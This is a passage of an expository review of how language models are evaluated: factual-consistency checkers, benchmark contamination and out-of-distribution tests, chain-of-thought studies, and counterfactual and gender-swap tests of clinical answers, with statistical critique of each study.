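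Some of these corruptions are easy to spot without reading the article. "Coach Bordeaux" sounds wrong, and a news summary is unlikely to mention "your estranged wife". A checker can learn to look for these oddities instead of comparing the sentence with its source, just as classifiers learned to label sentence pairs from only one of the sentences. Mistakes by real summarisers can read much more naturally. One article dated the game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, but a summariser wrote that it was developed "back in 1970".

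Kryściński and colleagues therefore tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarisers, which they labelled by hand. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the consistent and inconsistent classes, was 74%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT models trained on existing inference and fact-checking datasets scored about 52%, so training on artificial errors helped. But 74% is too low to rely on FactCC alone. If 100 of 1,000 summary sentences were inconsistent and the checker was right about 74% of each kind, it would catch 74 of the bad sentences and wrongly flag 234 of the 900 good ones, so about three in four of its warnings would be false alarms.

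Most of FactCC's mistakes on real summaries involved breaches of common sense, which are easy for people to notice but hard to produce with a rule for corrupting sentences. It also missed errors that depended on two sentences of a summary, because it checked one sentence at a time. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries, which restate the article in new words rather than copying phrases. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) explains more generally that artificial corruptions can hardly imitate every type of factual error.

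Later researchers put more weight on errors that models had actually made. *TRUE* (2022) compares checkers on several sets of human-labelled text, including 2,250 machine-written summaries in which three people judged every sentence. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries by modern language models, whose errors may differ from those of the summarisers that FactCC's designers studied. Kryściński and colleagues had tried to collect more human labels from crowd workers but gave up because the workers disagreed too often.

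Researchers now often use language models as checkers, and still test them with corrupted text. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues compared checkers that judge an answer against a correct reference answer in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. They took 100 reference answers and had a language model write a faithful paraphrase and four increasingly false versions of each. A good checker's score should fall at every step. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which would be −1 if the scores always fell in the right order. Llama 3.3, used as a judge, reached −0.86, and Prometheus 2, a small model designed for judging, reached −0.70. They found that splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one tracked the decline better than judges like these.

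Their published example shows how hard it is to decide what a checker ought to notice. The question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first false version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and dates the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A checker could find that error from the contradiction, without the reference answer. The first three false versions still name Britain as the former ruler, and the fourth changes it to Spain. A judge that checked only whether the text answered the question would be right to accept the first three, but in this test it would appear insensitive to errors.

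## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web?

A tester has to know what a model was trained on to build an out-of-distribution test. Researchers who trained their own models on a single dataset had this information. Developers now train large language models on much of the public web and rarely publish the training data, so outsiders can seldom be sure that a text is new to a model.

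### Distance from a known dataset

The older method was to train a model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers often chose the second dataset for its popularity, and that some common pairs hardly differed. They compiled the BOSS benchmark, which has one training dataset and three OOD test datasets for each of five tasks. They chose the test datasets partly by their measured distance from the training dataset.

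They measured the similarity of two datasets with SimCSE, a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They averaged the vectors in each dataset, then multiplied the cosine of the angle between the two averages by 100. IMDb and SST, two sets of film reviews often paired to test whether a model can tell praise from criticism, scored 84.62 out of 100.

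For this task they trained a T5 model on Amazon product reviews, because that dataset is large and covers 29 kinds of product. They then tested the model on the other candidate datasets.

| Test dataset | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen for BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94% | As training data |
| DynaSent | Deliberately difficult sentences | 57.30 | 47.38% | Yes |
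| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69% | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90% | Yes |

Distance from Amazon alone predicts the drop poorly. Of the four other datasets in the table, DynaSent is the closest to Amazon, yet the model did worst on it, probably because its makers selected and wrote sentences that classifiers get wrong. The model scored high on IMDb partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes the task easier. Yuan and colleagues also favored datasets that caused large drops, so the drops on BOSS do not show how much performance a model typically loses on unfamiliar text.

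GPT-3.5, given no examples, scored 74.46% on DynaSent and 68.33% on SemEval, far higher than the T5 model's scores. But the table measures distance from Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5 was trained on a vast amount of other text. Tweets and film reviews may have been as well represented in its training data as product reviews, and that data may have included the test items themselves. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is "still ambiguous which datasets are indeed OOD to LLMs". They regard a shift as confirmed only when the test material appeared after the developer had finished collecting training data.

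### New questions of a familiar kind

A tester can also commission questions that have never been on the web. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school problems modelled on GSM8K, without help from language models. Unlike template variants of GSM8K, which keep the original situations, these problems have new ones.

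A lower score on the new problems would be hard to interpret if they were harder, so the team tried to match the two sets. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one needing a specified number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the solver and writer disagreed. This cut 2,108 drafts to 1,419. After a further audit, the team removed more problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

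Several checks suggest that the match was good, though some of them are weak:

- **Appearance.** Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- **Human speed.** Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. So small a group could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty.
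- **Old models.** Models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. But GPT-2 solved under 1% of either, so it could hardly have done worse on the new one.

The table shows scores for some of the models tested and the change from GSM8K to GSM1k. The last column gives the change with a second prompt, which used different worked examples and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) | Change with second prompt |
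|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The largest drops came from small open models, while the leading models of 2024 did about as well on the new problems as on the old. The leading models' results are better evidence of equal difficulty than the comparison with GPT-2, because harder problems would probably have lowered their scores too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score dropped by 6.2 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, with the first prompt, but by only 2.3 points with the second. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL did about 3 points better on the new problems with the first prompt and 6.4 points worse with the second.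 Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so the first score probably reflected its formatting more than its mathematical ability.

Even models with large drops in accuracy could solve many new problems. Microsoft's phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved just over half of GSM1k, so it had not simply memorised answers.

To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although they assigned the text a high probability and their published training data include a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer can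 also inflate a score indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark or by choosing the model version that scores best on it.

GSM1k consists of new problems designed to be indistinguishable from those in GSM8K, so they are not out of distribution in the strict sense. They can show that a GSM8K score overstates a model's skill at this kind of problem, but a model that does well on them may still fail on other kinds.

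New questions also do not stay new. To test a commercial model, the team had to send the problems to its developer's servers. They kept the set private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, after which it could enter training data like any other benchmark.

### Questions from after the cutoff

A benchmark can avoid this problem by adding questions continually. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from regular contests on three websites and records the date of each contest. Testers score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not announced a cutoff. By the end of May 2024 the benchmark had 511 problems, the earliest from May 2023.

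The dates also allow a comparison between older and newer problems. DeepSeek's model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o on those after October 2023, and Mistral's Codestral on those after January 2024. DeepSeek's drop came at about the time its model was released, and GPT-4o's matched its stated training cutoff. If the contests had become harder, all three models should have declined together, so the different dates are good evidence of contamination. However, with only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only a lasting drop is informative.

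In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) object to relying on dates because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept training a model after its stated cutoff, and because it is hard to keep new problems as difficult as old ones. They propose tests with an endless supply of equivalent questions, such as Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

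Musawi and Lu's results show that some such questions are more familiar to a model than others. In December 2024, GPT-4o correctly encoded or decoded 82% of English texts with a shift of three places, but only 40% with a shift of six and 34% with a shift of nine. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to contamination, because a shift of three is far more common on web pages. With nonsense words, GPT-4o scored between 16% and 20% at all three shifts. Even when a program generates new texts to encode, a model may have trained on far more examples of one version of the task than another.

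### Same papers, different questions

If contamination raises scores on older material, scores should be lower on material from after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026; not the GSM1k team) found that whether this drop appears depends on the wording of the questions.

The test questions come from a pool of 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a common source of training text. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that need more than five steps of reasoning and have a single answer. GPT-4.1 then removed trivial and duplicate questions, and human checkers rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. This left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after its cutoff.

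| Model | Training cutoff | Mathematics (points) | Physics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
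| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

On average, accuracy was 2.19 points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. Most of the gain was in physics, where it averaged 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all eight models answered the same questions. If the later physics questions were easier, every model would have gained. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation, noting that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones. Easier questions could also hide a small advantage from contamination on the older papers.

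The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five terms from a paper's abstract. For a paper on random processes, a model had to supply the missing word in "local stability for [blank] processes". A model could not answer the reasoning question from the same paper by copying the abstract, since that question asked for an explicit bound on how far along a sequence one must look to find a stretch where its terms stay close together.

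Accuracy on the blanks fell by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions from 400 of the papers. These drops could be chance, since 2,000 blanks split evenly around a cutoff would give a standard error of about 2 points even if every blank were independent. The decline was clearer on abstracts from an earlier benchmark called RealMath, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

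Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. The team had o4-mini change the names, setting and test values in 400 of the benchmark's problems but keep the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only models from the original comparison that the team retested, no longer showed a clear decline after their cutoffs. This fits the idea that the models had benefited from remembering the original wording, but two related models are weak evidence for a general rule.

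Results differed for questions about news events. The team wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's record of current events, then had o4-mini reword them. Rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop after its cutoff only from 7.6 points to 5.0, as expected, since rewording a question does not give a model knowledge of an event it has never read about. A decline on such questions may mean that the model does not know the news, which is not evidence of contamination.

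### Tracing an answer to its source

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, using influence functions. An influence function estimates how much a training document contributed to a particular answer, without retraining the model:

influence of document *z* ≈ −∇*f* · (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. *G* adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and the small term *λI* keeps the calculation stable. The influence is large when changing the parameters to predict the document better would also make the answer more probable.

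This requires access to the training data, so the team used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with published data. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and wrote one question of each type about each paper. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 documents, including the 40 papers, by influence.

| Where the source paper ranked | Fill-in-the-blank | Reasoning question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
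| In the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |

The team tested forty papers, the most it could process on one chip in a day. The sample is large enough to show a real difference, since the 95% intervals for first place (roughly 62% to 88% and 9% to 32%) don't overlap, but much too small to show whether other models or kinds of document would give similar results. The comparison also favours the questions with blanks, because they contain most of the abstract word for word, and a document is likely to strongly influence a near-copy of itself. The result therefore shows that rewriting weakens the link between a question and its source, but not that the model had memorised the missing words.

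All 40 papers were in the training data regardless of the type of question asked, so Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be contaminated even if its scores do not decline. Their finding weakens the case for using a drop after the cutoff to detect contamination, but not LiveCodeBench's main recommendation to score models only on problems they cannot have seen.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

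Economists sometimes ask a language model to "forecast" a past event from the information available beforehand. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that if the outcome was in the training data, no result of such a test can separate forecasting skill from recall. Their argument has four premises:

1. The researcher wants to know what the model would have answered if its developer had trained it only on information from before the event.
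2. The available model learned from later information too, including the outcome.
3. Knowing the outcome could change the answer.
4. The researcher sees only the model's answers, and not what its parameters contain.

If a model's training data may include the outcome of an event, researchers cannot tell whether an accurate forecast came from skill or memory. An inaccurate forecast is no more informative, because a model trained on the outcome may be imitating someone who does not know it.

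The third premise limits the argument to certain tasks. It holds for picking out the company names in a 2007 article, because later events do not change them. But a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may judge differently whether an article about housing sounds optimistic, so the premise is not safe for that task.

Telling the model to ignore what it knew did not prevent recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. It was right only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023. The 40% figure is very imprecise because it covers only a handful of quarters, but nearly perfect accuracy for the years after 2010 is hard to explain without recall.

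Hiding names and dates is also an unreliable remedy. The researchers gave GPT-4o part of an investor conference call with the company's name, places, dates and figures replaced by letters. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018. A model that fails to identify the company may still recognise the state of the economy or the industry, so a failure does not prove that hiding the details worked. Training a model to forget has a similar weakness, because a researcher cannot tell whether it has forgotten the outcome or only stopped mentioning it.

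By this argument, accuracy on known events is no evidence that models can forecast, though they may still be able to. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a school problem can write another one, but cannot rerun the events of 2008 with a different outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing only on events after the cutoff, or using models trained on text up to a fixed date. The first option can be slow. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, a researcher needs about 190 independent forecasts, which would take nearly 50 years with a single quarterly figure. In practice, the researcher would need to test forecasts of many different things at once.

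### Small models with known training data

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about the training data by training a model themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and learned only to transform strings of letters.

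One of the two operations moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in turn, and the model had to write the string after each. The researchers could then test the model on a pair of operations they knew was missing from its training data.

On familiar pairs, the models got every problem completely right. When they had seen both operations but not that particular pair, they got 0.01% right. Their written steps help explain why. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet twice brings back the original word, so the correct steps for APPLE are NCCYR, then APPLE. Models that had never seen this pair wrote the first step correctly and then followed the most similar pair from training, which would give CCYRN.

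As well as giving wrong answers after correct working, models can reach correct answers through incorrect working. Shifting letters along the alphabet and then changing their positions gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate step, because they kept to the order they had learned.

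Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. However, the models quickly learned a new pair after a little extra training in which unfamiliar problems made up about 0.015% of the data.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about reasoning. The models also scored 0% on problems that used an operation missing from their training, but they had no information about what it did, and a person in the same position would fail too. The new pairs of operations are a fairer test, though a model that has seen only three pairs has had little chance to learn that operations can be combined freely.

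Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits how large the error on test questions can be:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/*δ*)/2*n*)

*B* is the largest possible error on one question, *n* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the limit does not hold. Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. The limit rises with this distance, but the actual error does not necessarily rise. If no test question could have occurred in training, as with strings of a new length, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is then consistent with any result from complete failure to perfect success, so evidence of how well the model performs has to come from the experiments.

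Zhao and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B further training on the letter problems and found similar results, which shows that the failures are not limited to tiny models. But narrow training can itself teach a model to repeat a fixed pattern, so this does not establish how the same models would handle an unfamiliar task that a user explained in words.

The paper also gives an everyday example: a Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal one. When a reporter tried the question for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it easily, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got it wrong. One informal trial proves little about reasoning in general, but it does show that not all large models made this mistake.

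The letter experiments are good evidence that a model trained on worked steps can learn to write fluent steps without learning a general method. They cannot show how often this happens in a model trained on millions of kinds of problems, some of which may require the same skills as the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to estimate how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data when developers keep that data secret.

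## Do clinical answers change when the patient's details change?

Medical advice should change when a relevant detail of a case changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the relevant detail is weight. The task is to calculate the starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 50 kg patient. Heparin spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 50 × 60 × 0.5, or 1,500 units. For a 100 kg patient, it is 3,000 units. Changing the patient from a man to a woman of the same weight does not change the calculation.

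As with the pencil questions, a test needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that should not. For models that answer questions about chest X-rays, *PSF-Med* (2026) recommends checking that the answers stay the same when the question is reworded and that they depend on the image.

### Cancer cases with an altered record

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested whether treatment recommendations change when they should. The 224 cases came from tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. A program altered the records along five dimensions. Before running any model, Turk wrote down how the recommendations should change.

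One alteration concerns HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach tumours make in excess and that certain drugs target. The program replaced "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" in the patient's record. The model should then stop recommending trastuzumab and three other HER2 drugs. A second language model compared the recommendations before and after the change and gave one of three scores:

- **1:** the model dropped all the HER2 drugs.
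- **0.5:** it dropped some of them, or expressed doubt only in its explanation.
- **0:** it still recommended them all.

The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all altered cases. Turk compared it with an existing rubric score, which mainly measures how many of the specialists' agreed treatments a model lists for the unaltered case. The table shows three of the six models.

| | Altered cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
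|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | – | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.480 |
| Causal Sensitivity Score | 789 | 0.394 | 0.309 | 0.473 |
| Biomarker result reversed | 129 | 0.415 | 0.326 | 0.496 |
| Failed earlier treatment added | 269 | 0.766 | 0.582 | 0.868 |
| Biomarker results deleted | 80 | 0.269 | 0.394 | 0.225 |
| Past surgery added or removed | 306 | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.172 |
| Cancer stage changed | 5 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 1.000 |

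Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have the same rubric score, but Claude responded much more often to the news that an earlier treatment had failed. The 18-point gap over 269 cases is too large to attribute to chance. A hospital choosing between the two models by rubric score alone would miss this difference.

Turk puts more weight on the finding that the two scores tend to rank the six models in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.49. This is weak evidence with only six models (*p* = 0.36). All six changed rank, but a random reshuffle would also move all six 37% of the time. The correlation is also close to zero without the surgery cases, though GPT-5.4 still comes last.

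The surgery cases are the least trustworthy part of the test. Every model scored below 18% on them, which Turk calls a universal safety blind spot. But the program sometimes deleted an operation while later notes still described the patient as "post-op", and sometimes added a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Three medical professionals checked 49 of the surgery results, and at least one of them flagged 29 as medically incoherent. A model scored zero if it kept its advice because of such a contradiction. Scores stayed low on the other 20 results, but there were only one to five of these per model.

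Turk also ran the models as agents on 100 of the surgery cases, where they had to look up each record section by section. Five of the six did better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7% to 27%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, although it looked up much the same sections as the others. That makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 had overlooked the information, but some of those records would have been incoherent too.

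One researcher wrote the scoring rules, and no independent clinician had vetted them. The HER2 rule is arguably too strict, because doctors also use one of the four drugs, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for some breast cancers that count as HER2-negative but have low levels of the HER2 protein. Turk ran each version only once at the default temperature, so a drug could disappear from a list by chance.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested diagnosis with a cleaner design, using 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. The second case in each pair has altered evidence that points to a different disease. They counted how often a model got the second case wrong after getting the first one right, which excludes diseases the model could not diagnose. Leading models did well on the first cases but often misdiagnosed the second ones.

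### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the patient's details the same and changed the answer options. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that the new option was correct, and the final test used 68 of the questions. In an example described in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, a newborn has an inward-turning foot and the right response is to reassure the parents. Once "Reassurance" is replaced, the model has to reject all the other original options to answer correctly.

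| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, altered (of 68) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text assigns three of these drops to different models, but the counts in its table support the figures above, as does the list in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The limits of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, as if they had been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68. This discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the large drops. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain, because a net loss of six questions is significant on an exact McNemar test only if no question went from wrong to right.

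Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both. A drop in accuracy would then suggest pattern matching. But the reasoning differs slightly, because a student can answer the original by recognising the best option, whereas the altered version requires enough confidence to rule out all the others. Exam questions often ask for the *best* next step, and once that option is removed, the second best may look acceptable. The clinician's check excluded 32 of the 100 questions, which suggests how often the substitution causes problems in medicine.

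People also find this format harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That drop is larger than DeepSeek-R1's or o3-mini's but smaller than the other four models', though the questions were different. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU and found that accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" was correct, but stayed close to normal when it was a wrong option. Accuracy fell because models tend not to choose the phrase, rather than because its presence confuses them.

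*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), which introduced the substitution that Bedi and colleagues used, supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, where guessing would give 25%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge to rule out the other options would score about as well as guessing, so this one must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues think models have learned from ordinary tests that this option is seldom right. Average scores also fell nearly as much on a university entrance exam that had never been public (50%) as on MMLU (57%), so memory of particular questions can't be the main cause.

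Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions that included "None of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so the model had partly learned to choose it more often.

I expect the weakness to matter in practice if a doctor gives a model a shortlist that omits the true diagnosis, a situation that the four non-reasoning models in the table handled badly. This doesn't show that their scores on the original questions came from pattern matching. One could test that by asking the same 68 questions without any options, or by giving the altered version to doctors, but Bedi and colleagues report neither test.

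### Swapping the patient's gender

When a detail should not matter, testers usually report the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the detail is changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that an ordinary paraphrase can produce almost the same flip rate as a change of gender, so a high rate after a gender change may not indicate bias. They swapped words such as "he" and "male" for their opposites in 919 MedQA questions where gender had no clinical relevance. Separately, they had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence of each question.

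| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | Difference (points) | *p* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 | 0.04 |

The paper's introduction attributes the 14.9% to DeepSeek-R1, but its appendix shows that both models were much smaller ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on its answers. The larger of the two flipped slightly more often after the gender swap, by about 13 questions in 919. So the well-known comparison of 14.9% with 14.1% comes from one small model and does not show that gender never matters.

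The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the gender swap. On one set of triage questions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased increased from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore told GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the same proportion of each question as the gender swap had changed.

This control can overturn a published result. *The MedPerturb Dataset*, by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, compared how models and clinicians respond to changes in a patient's gender and style of writing, and reported that the models were more sensitive. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama models with matched paraphrases as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. With 100 cases and a strict threshold, these tests could easily miss a small effect, but the method did detect an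 obvious one. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

Running the unchanged question twice is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, reran 500 cases unchanged to measure how often answers flip at random. In the Llama experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded the noise from rerunning the same question, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

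### Subtracting the paraphrase rate

Suppose a model chooses between a strong and a weak painkiller for 200 male patients. A tester rewrites each case with a female patient and, separately, paraphrases the original.

| Change | Flips | Strong to weak | Weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 30 (15%) | 24 | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 24 (12%) | 12 | 12 |

The tester should not attribute all 30 flips to gender. Subtracting the paraphrase flip rate leaves 3 percentage points, or six patients. If 12 cases flipped under both changes, then 18 flipped only when the gender changed and 12 only when the question was paraphrased. McNemar's test then gives *p* = 0.36, so the flip rates alone are not good evidence of an effect.

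The paraphrases moved as many patients to the strong drug as to the weak one, but the gender swap moved 24 patients to the weak drug and only 6 to the strong one, a net shift of 18 patients (9%) with a *p*-value of about 0.001. This model undertreats women, and only subtracting the paraphrase flip rate from the gender-swap flip rate would have missed most of the effect.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general reason. If a model prescribes the strong drug with probability *p* for a man and *q* for a woman, the chance that one answer for each will differ is:

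*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average rate of random flips + (*p* − *q*)²

Random flips are those that would occur between two runs of the same case. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, the random flip rate averages 49%, and the real difference of 10 points raises the total flip rate only to 50%. A flip rate no higher than the baseline is therefore not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a signed test for the direction of the flips, like the one applied to the 24 and 6 above.

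They also measured random variation by running 16 unchanged cases ten times each through an agent that makes a series of clinical decisions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of paired decisions differed overall. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for advising caution, so some of that variation may come from a vague question. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a baseline measured on one model can't be used for another.

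A high rate of answer changes under paraphrase is also a problem. If rewording one sentence changes the answer in 14% of cases, the advice is unreliable for both men and women.

### What happens to patients

None of these answers were used to treat patients. The flip rate does not account for harm, so a flip between two acceptable painkillers counts the same as one that sends home a patient with a heart attack. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to have clinicians define the acceptable actions for each case, which would help, but that work is not finished.

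The tests also leave out the doctor, who might catch a model's mistake or be persuaded by it. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which language models matched or outperformed clinicians, and cautions that most used simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Establishing that would take trials comparing patients whose doctors use a model with those whose doctors do not, and recording complications and deaths as well as the advice.

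## Does a lower score on altered questions show memorisation?

Many researchers take a lower score on altered questions as a sign that a model was reciting answers instead of reasoning. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A model with a general skill would do equally well on the original and altered questions.
2. This model does worse on the altered ones.
3. It therefore lacks the general skill.
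4. Without the general skill, it could only have answered the originals from memory.
5. It was therefore reciting.

The argument is logically valid, so its conclusion depends on whether a general skill guarantees equal scores on the original and altered questions, whether the drop in score is real, and whether memorisation is the only alternative to a general skill.

### Where the argument can fail

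A paired test and repeated runs can show whether a drop is real, but even a model with a general skill may score lower on altered questions. Someone who understands long multiplication still makes more mistakes with six-digit numbers than with two-digit ones. Equal scores are a fair expectation only if the altered questions are as easy and as clear as the originals.

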